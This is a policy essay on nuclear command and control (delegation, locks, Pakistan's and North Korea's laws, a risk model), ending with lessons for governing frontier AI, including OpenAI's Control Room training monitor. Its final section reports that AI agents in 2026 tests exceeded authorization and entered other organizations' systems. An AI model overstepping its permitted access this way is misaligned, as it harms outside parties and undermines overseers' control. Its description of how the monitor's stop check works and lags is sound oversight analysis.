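The military holds at most half the seats on this committee by Lewis and Tertrais's count, which lists five civilians, four officers and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military staff that manages the arsenal. The 2010 law also made the division's head the secretary instead of a full member. Lewis and Tertrais nevertheless suggest that the military would really decide, because they say it has a majority. The army's power over Pakistani politics is a stronger reason for their conclusion.

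That power grew in November 2025, when the 27th amendment to the constitution made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of all the defence forces as well. The amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, which an officer of any service could hold. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. Under The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025*, the prime minister appoints this commander from among the army's generals, on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may review the choice. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* reported the first appointment, of General Aamer Raza, in July 2026.

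On 20 August 2026 parliament amended the 2010 law to match the new command structure. News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026) reported the Senate's vote. The law minister called the changes technical, according to Arab News' *Pakistan parliament gives chief of defense forces operational command over military* (2026), while the opposition walked out of the National Assembly. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the abolished chairman with the army chief wherever the old law named the chairman, and gives the new strategic commander a seat on the Authority. The number of officers on the Authority apparently stays at four, but one of them is now the army chief and another is a general he recommended.

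Critics and defenders disagree about how much this matters. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) emphasizes that Munir gains full command of the Strategic Plans Division. The European Union asylum agency's *Pakistan Army* states that the strategic commander reports through the army's chain of command. An opinion article in Asia Times calls the new post "organizational housekeeping" and points out that a civilian still heads the system. Formally, the prime minister does still chair the Authority, which still decides on use, but the people who guard the warheads, prepare them and advise the prime minister now answer more directly to one officer.

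A less-discussed clause of the 2010 law lets the prime minister, after consulting the Authority, delegate the Authority's powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division, who may pass them on to "any employee". The 2026 text replaces the chairman with the army chief throughout, so the army chief would now be able to receive these powers. Nobody outside the government knows whether a prime minister has ever delegated release authority under this clause. In the early 2000s Pakistani planners denied any plan to delegate it.

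Officials also say that a military officer would take over the prime minister's role only if the first six people in the line of succession, all civilians, were dead or out of reach. That would be reassuring if true, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the officials' statements.

### Short-range weapons in South Asia

Pakistan and India have both relied on keeping warheads separate from missiles. In peacetime, the forces that would launch Pakistan's missiles do not control the warheads. According to a former official, three people share the code that enables a weapon. In India, civilian scientists at the atomic energy department and the defence research organization traditionally held the warheads until the government gave an order, so a military officer acting alone would have had no warhead to launch.

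In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres. It is meant to stop Indian armoured columns soon after they cross the border, which is hard to do if the warheads are stored far away. The launchers would have to be near the front, and the warheads would have to reach them before Indian troops or aircraft did. Once a battery had its warheads, its commander might lose contact with headquarters while Indian tanks approached. NATO commanders had the same problem in West Germany in the 1950s, and Eisenhower responded by delegating authority in advance.

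Pakistani officials insist that top leaders keep control of the Nasr missile. That may be so, and Pakistan could keep the warheads in depots until very late in a crisis. But then the missiles might not be ready in time, and India might doubt the threat. If Pakistan sent the warheads forward early, its council would have less control over them in the most dangerous days of the crisis.

India's policy is to answer any nuclear attack with massive retaliation, even a small strike on Indian tanks inside Pakistan. An Indian prime minister might hesitate to destroy cities in reply and might want smaller, faster options, but these would bring Indian warheads closer to their launchers too.

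Some of that movement has happened for other reasons. Indian submarines must carry complete weapons on patrol, and newer land missiles come in sealed canisters that make it easier to keep a warhead attached. An official military doctrine from 2017 described the Strategic Forces Command as controlling all of India's warheads as well as its missiles. If that is accurate, the scientists no longer have separate custody.

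India's doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister alone, although only a Political Council of senior ministers may authorize nuclear use. Vipin Narang, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, thinks the prime minister may be unable in practice to release the weapons without the national security adviser, who connects the council to the forces. India has no legal line of succession to the prime minister, but it has announced an alternate chain of command in case an attack kills the leaders.

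The fighting of May 2025 suggests that a council can be useful before anyone considers firing. On 10 May, after Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was planned. A ceasefire followed the same day. The announcement was probably a warning to India and Washington, and Pakistan could withdraw it without losing anything.

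### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's 2013 law allowed nuclear use only on a final order from the supreme commander. The law that replaced it in September 2022 still gives Kim Jong Un all the power to decide, with the help of a command body whose members he appoints. But it adds that if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike is to follow automatically and immediately, under a plan fixed in advance, against targets that include the enemy's command.

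The law does not define "automatically". North Korea could have built a machine that launches missiles without human action, though no public evidence suggests it has. Much more likely, officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim during an attack. Such orders would give them authority in advance, but would require them to strike rather than just permit it. The officers would also need everything required for a launch, including the warheads, before the attack. Kim would have to trust them with this during a crisis, when he would have most reason to fear a coup.

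Perimeter requires nuclear explosions on Russian soil, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack, which may be conventional, put the command system in danger. An air strike on a communications centre might qualify, as might an attack that damaged the network by mistake. Another provision of the law permits nuclear use if an attack on the leadership appears imminent.

South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, and the automatic clause is plainly a reply. To deter such a strike, the clause only has to be believed, so Kim had good reason to publish it whether or not his forces can carry it out. North Korean state media have since described drills with a management system called the "nuclear trigger", but outsiders can't tell how it works. Lewis and Tertrais found that North Korea was the only nuclear state that did not claim to require two people at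 certain points in the chain, and they could not identify a settled successor to Kim.

### Sharing the locks

American officials saw early on that an unauthorized Soviet launch would be as deadly for the United States as an unauthorized American one, and that locks on American weapons guarded only against the second. In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union. The Soviets developed a similar system, but it isn't clear how much the American offer contributed.

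The law kept American officials from simply giving France information about weapon design, so from the early 1970s they helped through a method called negative guidance. French scientists described their work on locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, so the French could learn a good deal without being given drawings.

China asked the United States for help fitting locks to Chinese nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. Explaining how to fit a modern lock could have revealed how American warheads work, but refusing left the United States less sure that China could stop an officer from using a weapon without orders.

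After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering locks to Pakistan but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable the weapons. This fear was reasonable, because a lock must be able to block every attempt to fire, and the buyer of a foreign lock cannot easily prove that no one else controls it. According to the New York Times in November 2007, the United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistan developed its own coded locks, which American officials believed to be sound.

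Harold Agnew, whose tour of the NATO bases in 1960 led to the first American locks, wanted the technology shared with anyone who had the bomb. He said the most important thing was to prevent unauthorized use, whether the country was India, Pakistan, China or Iran. The objection is that a government with good locks may feel safer sending its weapons out to more units, as the United States did in Europe in the 1960s. Once the weapons are there, a lock would still be better than none.

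### Ukraine's inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. About 1,900 strategic warheads remained, for bombers and 176 intercontinental missiles.

Ukraine had the weapons but could not readily use them, because Moscow controlled the missiles' electronic locks and command system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, could not launch the missiles on his soil. Under an agreement of December 1991, the Russian president was to decide on any use with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which all had Soviet weapons. This gave Kravchuk a formal veto, but he had no device to physically stop Moscow from launching the missiles.

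Ukraine might eventually have broken the locks. It had factories that had built Soviet missiles and their guidance equipment, and many of the officers at the bases had sworn loyalty to the new state. Jerome Wiesner had warned Kennedy in 1962 that early American locks would not defeat a government with time and skilled people, and Ukraine had both. But it would also have needed new targeting data, its own command network, and some way to maintain warheads that came from Russian factories. Intercontinental missiles were also poorly suited to hitting a neighbour. The bombers' cruise missiles would probably have been quicker to make usable, though Moscow might have noticed the work and tried to stop it.

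In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine gave up the material for a deterrent rather than a working one, though many people have argued since Russia's invasions of 2014 and 2022 that the weapons would have protected it. To deter Russia with them, Ukraine would first have had to take control of them, against the opposition of both Moscow and Washington, while its economy was collapsing.

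## Weighing central control against delegation

A British submarine captain has everything he needs on board to launch, whereas India long left its warheads with civilian scientists. Peter Feaver offered a general explanation for such differences in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (*International Security*, winter 1992–93). Reliable information about the newer nuclear states was scarce, so he reasoned from general principles about what would shape their systems.

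### Time pressure and trust

Assertive control keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons and the means of carrying it out with the leaders, while delegative control lets the officers who have the weapons use them without further action by the leaders. Feaver expected the choice to depend partly on how quickly a state thinks it must be able to fire. This time pressure is greatest for a country with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy nearby, because one attack might destroy all its weapons. The choice also depends on trust between civilian leaders and soldiers. A government that fears a coup has good reason to keep usable nuclear weapons away from its officers.

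Delegation suits a state that may need to fire quickly and trusts its officers, while central control suits one that has more time and distrusts them. Eisenhower's instructions fit the first case, since he feared a surprise attack and trusted the few commanders he authorized. But the theory gives no clear answer for a state that needs to fire quickly and doesn't trust its officers.

### Organizations with their own interests

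In Feaver's theory, leaders choose a command system to suit their country's position. Scott Sagan doubts that leaders have that much control. He argues that large organizations follow their own interests and routines, and that the armed services do so even with nuclear weapons. Drawing partly on Sagan, Arceneaux (2021) writes in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that the services want money and equipment, freedom to run their own affairs, and command over how they fight. He quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that military leaders "prefer poverty with autonomy to wealth with dependency". Delegative control gives officers the weapons and makes them less dependent on the capital during a battle, so they tend to favour it whether or not the country needs it.

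Working locks came late to Minuteman missiles and submarines, which supports much of this. But a service's interests can lead it to accept a lock, as Strategic Air Command did when it wanted to employ fewer launch officers. Even a powerful army does not always get what it wants. Israel's army has great influence over security policy, but civilians have kept it out of nuclear planning since the early 1960s.

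Routines can also decay without anyone deciding to change them. Davis describes how American nuclear equipment became obsolete after the Cold War and people began to question the competence of those in charge. In 2008, after a series of blunders, Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian and military heads. If Sagan is right, anyone judging a command system should give little weight to official policy until someone has checked what the crews can actually do.

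### Rushing the person at the top

Central control can stop a colonel from starting a nuclear war, but it doesn't ensure that the president decides well. Bruce Blair objected that the American procedure gives the president only a few minutes to decide and strong pressure to launch. Davis adds that in an extreme crisis, generals might urge the president to strike first, arguing that the side that does so will have more weapons left and might paralyse the other side's command. Davis imagines an adviser saying in a hallway that striking first is the only chance of national survival, even if it is not a strong one.

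The information shown to the president could make advice to strike first more persuasive. For example, a chart of the weapons each side would have left makes a first strike look attractive. Davis wants such aids also to show how much destruction would follow and how certain anyone is that an attack is coming.

Several senior officials disliked the pressure for speed but could not remove it. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's Defense Secretary, did not consider launching under attack a long-term solution. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, called it "hair trigger and irresponsible" but lost the argument inside the administration. Blair's objection therefore matters when comparing central control with delegation, because a system with one decision-maker still carries some risk of wrongful use.

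### The need for an assured response

Defenders of delegation reply that nuclear weapons deter only if the enemy expects retaliation. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes forces that fail safe from forces that fail deadly. If no orders arrive, a force that fails safe stays unused, while one that fails deadly leaves the decision to whoever has the weapons. An enemy who thinks a force will fail safe may conclude that killing the leaders is worth trying.

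The problem is worse for a state that relies on nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that Pakistan must design its battlefield nuclear force to fail deadly if communications break down. Otherwise India could disarm it by jamming a radio network.

A response can be assured without being immediate, so Davis proposes planning for a delay of many hours. He would permit launch under attack only as an option during extreme alert, and predelegation only during high or extreme alert. Commanders could pass authority down through their subordinates only in a war already under way. He also mentions a variant that would let submarine commanders receive authority during major tension with a comparable power.

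### A model with invented numbers

Narang warns that the risk of unauthorized use accumulates over the years in any system that delegates in peacetime, even a well-run one. The small model below illustrates how fast this could happen. All its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that *n* people have the authority and ability to use nuclear weapons, and that each independently has the same chance *p* of using them wrongfully in any year. The chance that one person does not do so in a given year is 1 − *p*. Over *t* years there are *nt* person-years, so the chance that nobody does so is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), and the chance of at least one wrongful use is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

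Let *p* be one in a thousand per year and *t* be ten years. Seven holders accumulate 70 person-years, so the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.999^70, or about 7 percent. With fifty holders, the total is 500 person-years and the chance is about 39 percent.

On the other hand, suppose that a decapitation attack has a 50% chance of killing or cutting off each holder, again independently. The attack prevents a response only if it kills or cuts off all *n* of them, and the chance of that is 0.5^*n*.

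| People with authority | Chance of wrongful use in ten years | Chance that an attack blocks any response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 7 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 39% | Practically zero |

Increasing the number of people who can order nuclear use from one to seven removes nearly all the danger of a blocked response. Going from seven to 50 adds almost no assurance of a response but makes wrongful use nearly six times as likely. On these numbers, a leader who delegates at all should choose a few senior commanders and forbid them to pass the authority on. Commanders in the Pacific reportedly passed on the authority they had been given.

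The middle column applies in every decade, but the last column matters only if an attack comes. If the chance of a decapitation attack in ten years is 2 percent, sole authority leaves a 1 percent chance of an unanswered attack. Giving seven people authority would almost eliminate that risk but add nearly 6 percentage points to the chance of wrongful use. If both outcomes are equally bad, seven holders are better than one only when the chance of an attack in ten years is above about 12 percent.

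The two outcomes are probably not equally bad. Retaliation cannot save the people an attack has already killed, whereas wrongful use might start a war that would not otherwise have happened. The result also depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the ten-year risk falls to about 0.7 percent for seven holders and 5 percent for fifty.

### Where the model breaks down

Officers in the same command have similar training and read the same reports, so their mistakes are not independent. In the extreme case, a false report would convince all fifty or none. The ten-year chance of wrongful use would then be only 1 percent, the same as for one person, but if it happened, all fifty would act at once.

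The case for delegation is also weaker if everyone who holds authority depends on the same equipment. If there is a 5 percent chance that an attack will disable the radio network they all use to reach the crews, the chance of a response cannot exceed 95 percent, however many people hold authority. The two-person rule similarly reduces risk less when the second officer's decision depends on the first's. If the second officer has to agree, and would independently make the same mistake one time in a thousand, the yearly risk falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. If the second officer is a subordinate who goes along nine times in ten, it falls only to nine in ten thousand.

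The model also spreads the risk evenly over the years, although an officer is far more likely to misuse a weapon in battle than in peacetime. Suppose the risk is negligible in quiet years, but one crisis in the decade gives each holder a 1 percent chance of wrongful use. The total risk is then about 7 percent with seven holders and about 39 percent with fifty, almost the same as before. But the whole danger falls within a few days, so nine peaceful years provide no evidence of how large it is.

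The model's largest omission is the enemy's reaction. If an enemy knows that several commanders can retaliate, it may give up on a decapitation strike, and preventing an attack is worth much more than answering one. In the model, delegating to seven commanders would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than 6 percentage points. Secret instructions such as Eisenhower's cannot have this effect, because the enemy does not know about them.

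An enemy might also react by attacking sooner, before more officers receive the authority to use nuclear weapons, or by trying to cut officers off from their commanders. B. S. Nagal, a retired general who commanded India's nuclear forces, has suggested that India would target Pakistan's communications in a war. That could leave Pakistani officers in the field with usable weapons and nobody to tell them to hold back.

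Delegation might also lower the leader's *p* by making him less hasty, as defenders of Russia's Perimeter system claim. If the leader's haste is the main danger, as Blair thought, a few trusted deputies could make the whole system safer, even though in the formula they only add risk.

### Comparing the nuclear states

Arceneaux has tried to fill the gap in Feaver's theory with a third type of control. He classifies control by when a state hands over the ability to use its weapons. Control is *delegative* if this happens in peacetime, *conditional* if it happens early in a crisis, and *assertive* if it happens only late in one.

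To predict which type a state will adopt, he first asks whether it has a neighbour with a much stronger conventional army and open ground to attack across. He then asks whether the regime faces threats at home, such as a coup or rebellion. The military's independence determines the type only if both answers are no. The table adds a country that seems to fit each prediction.

| Stronger army next door | Threats at home | Predicted control | Possible example |
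|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Delegative | France in the Cold War |
| Yes | Yes | Conditional | Pakistan |
| No | Yes | Assertive | South Africa under apartheid |
| No | No | Delegative if the military is independent, otherwise assertive | Britain (delegative), India (assertive) |

Arceneaux tested the theory on Britain, India and Pakistan, partly by interviewing political and military figures in India and Pakistan. Britain is a useful case because the Soviet threat has gone but submarine crews can still launch without a code from shore. The Navy's long success in resisting locks can explain this, but time pressure alone cannot.

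In a later essay on crisis stability, Arceneaux argued that conditional control creates its own dangers. When a state moves warheads from storage to combat units, an enemy may think an attack is coming and strike first. The military also gains influence over nuclear decisions just when political leaders may be trying to calm the crisis. He considered assertive control the least dangerous type in a crisis, though a state that adopts it accepts that it may be unable to answer a first strike.

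In early 2023, Arceneaux applied this to the war in Ukraine. If Vladimir Putin thought that Ukraine or NATO was approaching one of his red lines, he might start preparing nuclear weapons before anyone crossed it. Western governments might see the preparations and help Ukraine attack the weapons, which would give Russia a reason to use them before losing them. In Korea, a large American and South Korean exercise could set off a similar sequence without either side wanting a nuclear war.

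Outsiders can do little to redesign a rival's command system, but Arceneaux thinks they can reduce the threats that lead the rival to delegate early, most easily by not talking about overthrowing its government. Pulling troops back would be more convincing but might invite aggression.

His argument raises a difficulty for Davis's plan, which would also postpone delegation until a high alert. American missiles already carry their warheads, so a president could hand over authority without any movement that would alarm an enemy. But commanders would still receive that authority when information was poor and tempers were high.

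This research calls for caution because only about ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, and specialists disagree on how to classify them. Narang suspects that India may also delegate early in a crisis, which would contradict its place in the table. He also adds a category for states that might delegate in the middle of a war. South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb if it was losing a war, to bring in the United States, and might never have given its officers one to use.

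Narang points out that researchers often infer a state's command system from its nuclear strategy because they can't observe the system directly. If they then find that strategy predicts command systems, they may only be repeating their own assumption.

Some of the facts are also uncertain or out of date. Arceneaux wrote that Russia keeps warheads off its ballistic missiles in peacetime, but this applies mainly to shorter-range weapons, since its long-range missiles carry warheads all the time. He classed China as assertive before the Pentagon reported on its newly loaded silos. The research is much more useful for identifying what could go wrong under each arrangement than for judging how likely it is.

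### What the absence of unauthorized use proves

No officer is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority. In the 1990s, optimists such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable. Pessimists, including Sagan and Feaver, disagreed. The record since then favours the optimists, but how strongly depends on how often something could have gone wrong.

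If fifty people held authority for thirty years, the record would cover 1,500 person-years. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongful use per year, there would be a 22 percent chance of no wrongful use in that time. With seven holders, the chance would be 81 percent. Rejecting a yearly risk of one in a thousand per person at the usual 95 percent standard would take about 3,000 person-years without an incident. The record is evidence against very high risks, however. If the yearly risk per person were one in a hundred, the chance of 1,500 person-years without wrongful use would be less than one in a million.

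Most of those years were quiet, and the important test is how an officer acts when he is under attack, has a usable weapon and cannot reach his leaders. Few people have been in or near that position, though Soviet officers in Cuba came close in 1962. If there have been five such cases, a number also invented for illustration, the absence of wrongful use so far cannot rule out even a 45 percent chance of it in each case.

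Secrecy also makes dangerous moments harder to count. After the false alarm of November 1979, officials told the press that an airman had loaded the wrong training tape. According to Davis, documents released in 2012 showed that this account was milder than the facts justified, and that the cause was a software fault that apparently nobody could reproduce. For 33 years, anyone who used the public record to judge the warning system relied on a false explanation. Governments have at least as much reason to hide an officer's misconduct.

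A system that has only been lucky can have the same record as a safe one. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because few people would be left to study it if one of the crises had ended in general nuclear war.

### Control after the first release

Most safeguards on American nuclear weapons are designed to prevent unauthorized use before the President has ordered anything. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) argues that these safeguards become much weaker after a first limited strike. In its scenario, Russia uses a few low-yield nuclear weapons against NATO forces, and the President orders a limited reply while leaving the White House for a helicopter.

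The president could send the crews a *selective unlock code*, which lets them fire only particular missiles at particular targets. But he would have reasons to authorize more. A missile might fail, or an important target might appear only briefly. Russia might attack the silos, or China might enter the war, while his communications were down. He might therefore approve further strikes in advance, or release a *universal unlock code*, which would let silo and submarine crews launch all their missiles. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's war room could then order more strikes without him. This would be similar to the advance permission that Eisenhower spent three years drafting, but the president would be granting it within minutes.

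In the model's terms, the number of people able to misuse a weapon would rise sharply when each of them was most likely to do so. The locks in the warheads, called permissive action links, would not help, because technicians open them before fitting long-range missile warheads to the missiles. A submarine crew that has fired one missile can pause the launch sequence and resume later without repeating all the checks. If later messages arrived garbled, the crew might have to guess whether the President wanted more missiles fired.

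Restoring control would take much longer than releasing it. The National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and people would have to carry them to every missile base and submarine, along with the equipment for changing them. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines might need weeks to return to port. If the President agreed to a ceasefire the same evening, he would have to rely on the crews' obedience until the codes were changed. Russia would probably take any further launch as his decision.

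This scenario depends on what the President chooses to release. He could send only the selective code and accept that some strikes might fail. But he would then risk leaving the remaining forces unable to respond if he died within the hour, which he would have much more reason to fear once a nuclear exchange had begun.

Blair and colleagues conclude that no command system can offer both the flexibility that limited nuclear war demands and full protection against unauthorized launch, so they want the United States to rely less on limited strikes. A faster way to change the codes would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a submarine that cannot receive an order to stop cannot receive a new code either.

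## What carries over to decisions about dangerous AI systems

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems must decide who may train a system that could do great harm, let staff use it, or release it to the public. Many writers have looked to nuclear weapons for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. RAND, an American research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering.

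*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws a direct comparison with the coded locks on nuclear weapons. It proposes dividing control over the "start switch" of a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The chips would start a job only if every voting party had cryptographically signed it. The voters could include a regulator, an independent auditor or an international body. They would need to know enough about the run to judge it, although some details might be commercially sensitive.

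The paper cites permissive action links as a precedent and describes them as requiring several people to unlock a weapon. Only some arrangements do, because one person can hold a code. The proposal is closer to the arrangement for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which required one American key and one allied key. The comparisons below with Eisenhower's instructions, custody and the Minuteman locks do not come from these works.

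### Who decides at three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for handling their most dangerous models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Who decides | Who oversees them | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
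| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Public risk reports, with external review in some cases |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Outside testing, promised for GPT-6 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named | Information for governments in some cases |

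None of these procedures requires a government's consent.

Anthropic's two officials normally inform the board and the Trust, a body of trustees separate from the management, after approving a risk report. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. This resembles the second consent that some reformers want for a first nuclear strike. The exception covers the right danger, because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always make that argument. But the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two officials the exception is meant to check.

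Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, so the company may well have already made the decision they are commenting on. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier.

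OpenAI's board committee can halt the release of a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which also writes that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court to two formal requests for delay. Nobody has comparable power over an American president's nuclear order. When Paul Christiano, a technology adviser to the US government, joined the committee in 2026, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*).

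Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify what its "governance function" is, whereas NSC-30, the 1948 paper that founded sole authority, named the President as the decision-maker. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, criticizes the framework for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

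OpenAI has suggested that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement should be decided above the level of a company. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's view that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". It is unclear who would make those choices or what would bind the company to them.

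### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest danger level in its framework, for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a Critical model could find unknown flaws in secure software, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, while a model at the next level down, High, needs them only before release.

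OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to test the model's cyber abilities before deployment, but it would still decide whether to release Astra, whatever they found.

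OpenAI held back a second time with GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

These are good examples of leaders restraining a valuable product, though the public relies mainly on the company's own account of their reasons. Holding back a release is the easiest decision for leaders to enforce, because a release needs servers, a product and an announcement. Supervising everything that staff do with a model before its release is harder.

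The company can also change the rules. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Sole authority over nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, because it rests on a policy that any president could change.

### What may happen without a new decision

Eisenhower gave his commanders advance authority because he might be dead or out of reach. A company's leaders can usually be reached, but they cannot approve every experiment, so they give general permission for much of the work.

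Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months instead of with each new model. Staff may start using a more dangerous model between reports. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions, but outsiders may not learn of a decision until staff have used the model for weeks.

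Google DeepMind's rules are less strict before release. If a model could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, the company must judge its safeguards against misuse adequate before releasing the model, but not before letting staff use it or developing it further. If a model could speed up AI research or escape human control, the company must also make this judgment before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. In either case, the company must protect the model from theft.

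A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if it has become capable enough to undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier version. Someone has to decide whether it has, much as Eisenhower's commanders had to decide whether an attack was "major".

AI agents make advance permission harder. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each step. During tests in 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their developers had authorized and got into other organizations' systems. OpenAI had not decided to attack anyone, but its agents had enough access to do so.

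Eisenhower chose his few commanders personally and sent Gates to make sure they understood the spirit of the instructions. Developers have no reliable way to do the same with an AI agent. OpenAI writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment" (a match between a model's aims and its developers' intentions) "to prevent harm". It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them. If an agent can pass work to other agents, the developer also faces the problem of subdelegation, because the last agent in the chain may receive a very distorted version of the original limits.

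Delegating the power to stop is much safer. At OpenAI, a second model watches each advanced model during training and can have a job shut down, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report by The Insider. OpenAI says this monitor caught an incident in September, after which the company paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October. If the monitor stops a job by mistake, the company loses an experiment. A nuclear state cannot delegate the power to stop as freely, because an enemy might exploit it to prevent retaliation.

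### A lock on research jobs

Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026, is probably the nearest thing to a permissive action link now in use at an AI developer. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. A central service gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with the service that the job still has permission. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the service refuses all further requests.

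A stop may not take effect for up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If the service fails, every request is refused. According to The Insider, OpenAI first applied this refusal rule to research on the most advanced models and planned to extend it to other research within days.

Bellovin reasoned that a weapon lock must block a path that every firing has to take. OpenAI applied the same principle when it put its check in the software that runs the models. Researchers write many different programs and keep changing them, but every program must use that software. The company also keeps looking for models running outside the system. An inspector would want to see the results of that search, because a control can be in place without restraining anyone, as with the Minuteman lock that crews could open without help.

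Control Room largely avoids the always/never dilemma, because a researcher without permission usually only has to wait. OpenAI can therefore use a system that shuts everything down whenever there is doubt. Such a system would be harder to use for a model that a hospital or an army depended on at every moment.

Every job in which a model acts as an agent must also belong to an approved *safety case*, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. Wiesner told Kennedy that it matters who holds the number that opens a weapon lock, and it matters in the same way who can approve a safety case. If a research team could approve its own, Control Room would stop jobs after something went wrong, but the original decision to allow them would remain with the team.

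### Guarding the weights

Control Room protects a model only while it runs on OpenAI's own research systems. A trained model is a large set of numbers called *weights*, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it on software that doesn't require authorization. Similarly, the Minuteman's launch lock did not protect a warhead once it was removed from its missile.

Developers therefore also try to keep custody of the weights. OpenAI strengthened the encryption of its models' weights during Astra's development. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, some of which were already in place. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee would need a physical authentication device, a stated reason and, under a form of the two-person rule, approval from another employee.

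Google DeepMind recommends stronger security as models become more dangerous, using a scale developed by RAND. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, it recommends security somewhat above the second level, including background checks and teams that look for disloyal insiders. The third level, for models that substantially accelerate AI research, adds measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone. The company recommends the fourth level for a model that could fully automate that research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

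Protection against insiders has gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users and that few employees could steal the weights. This was a reasonable judgement about that danger, but a lock would most need to restrain those same few employees.

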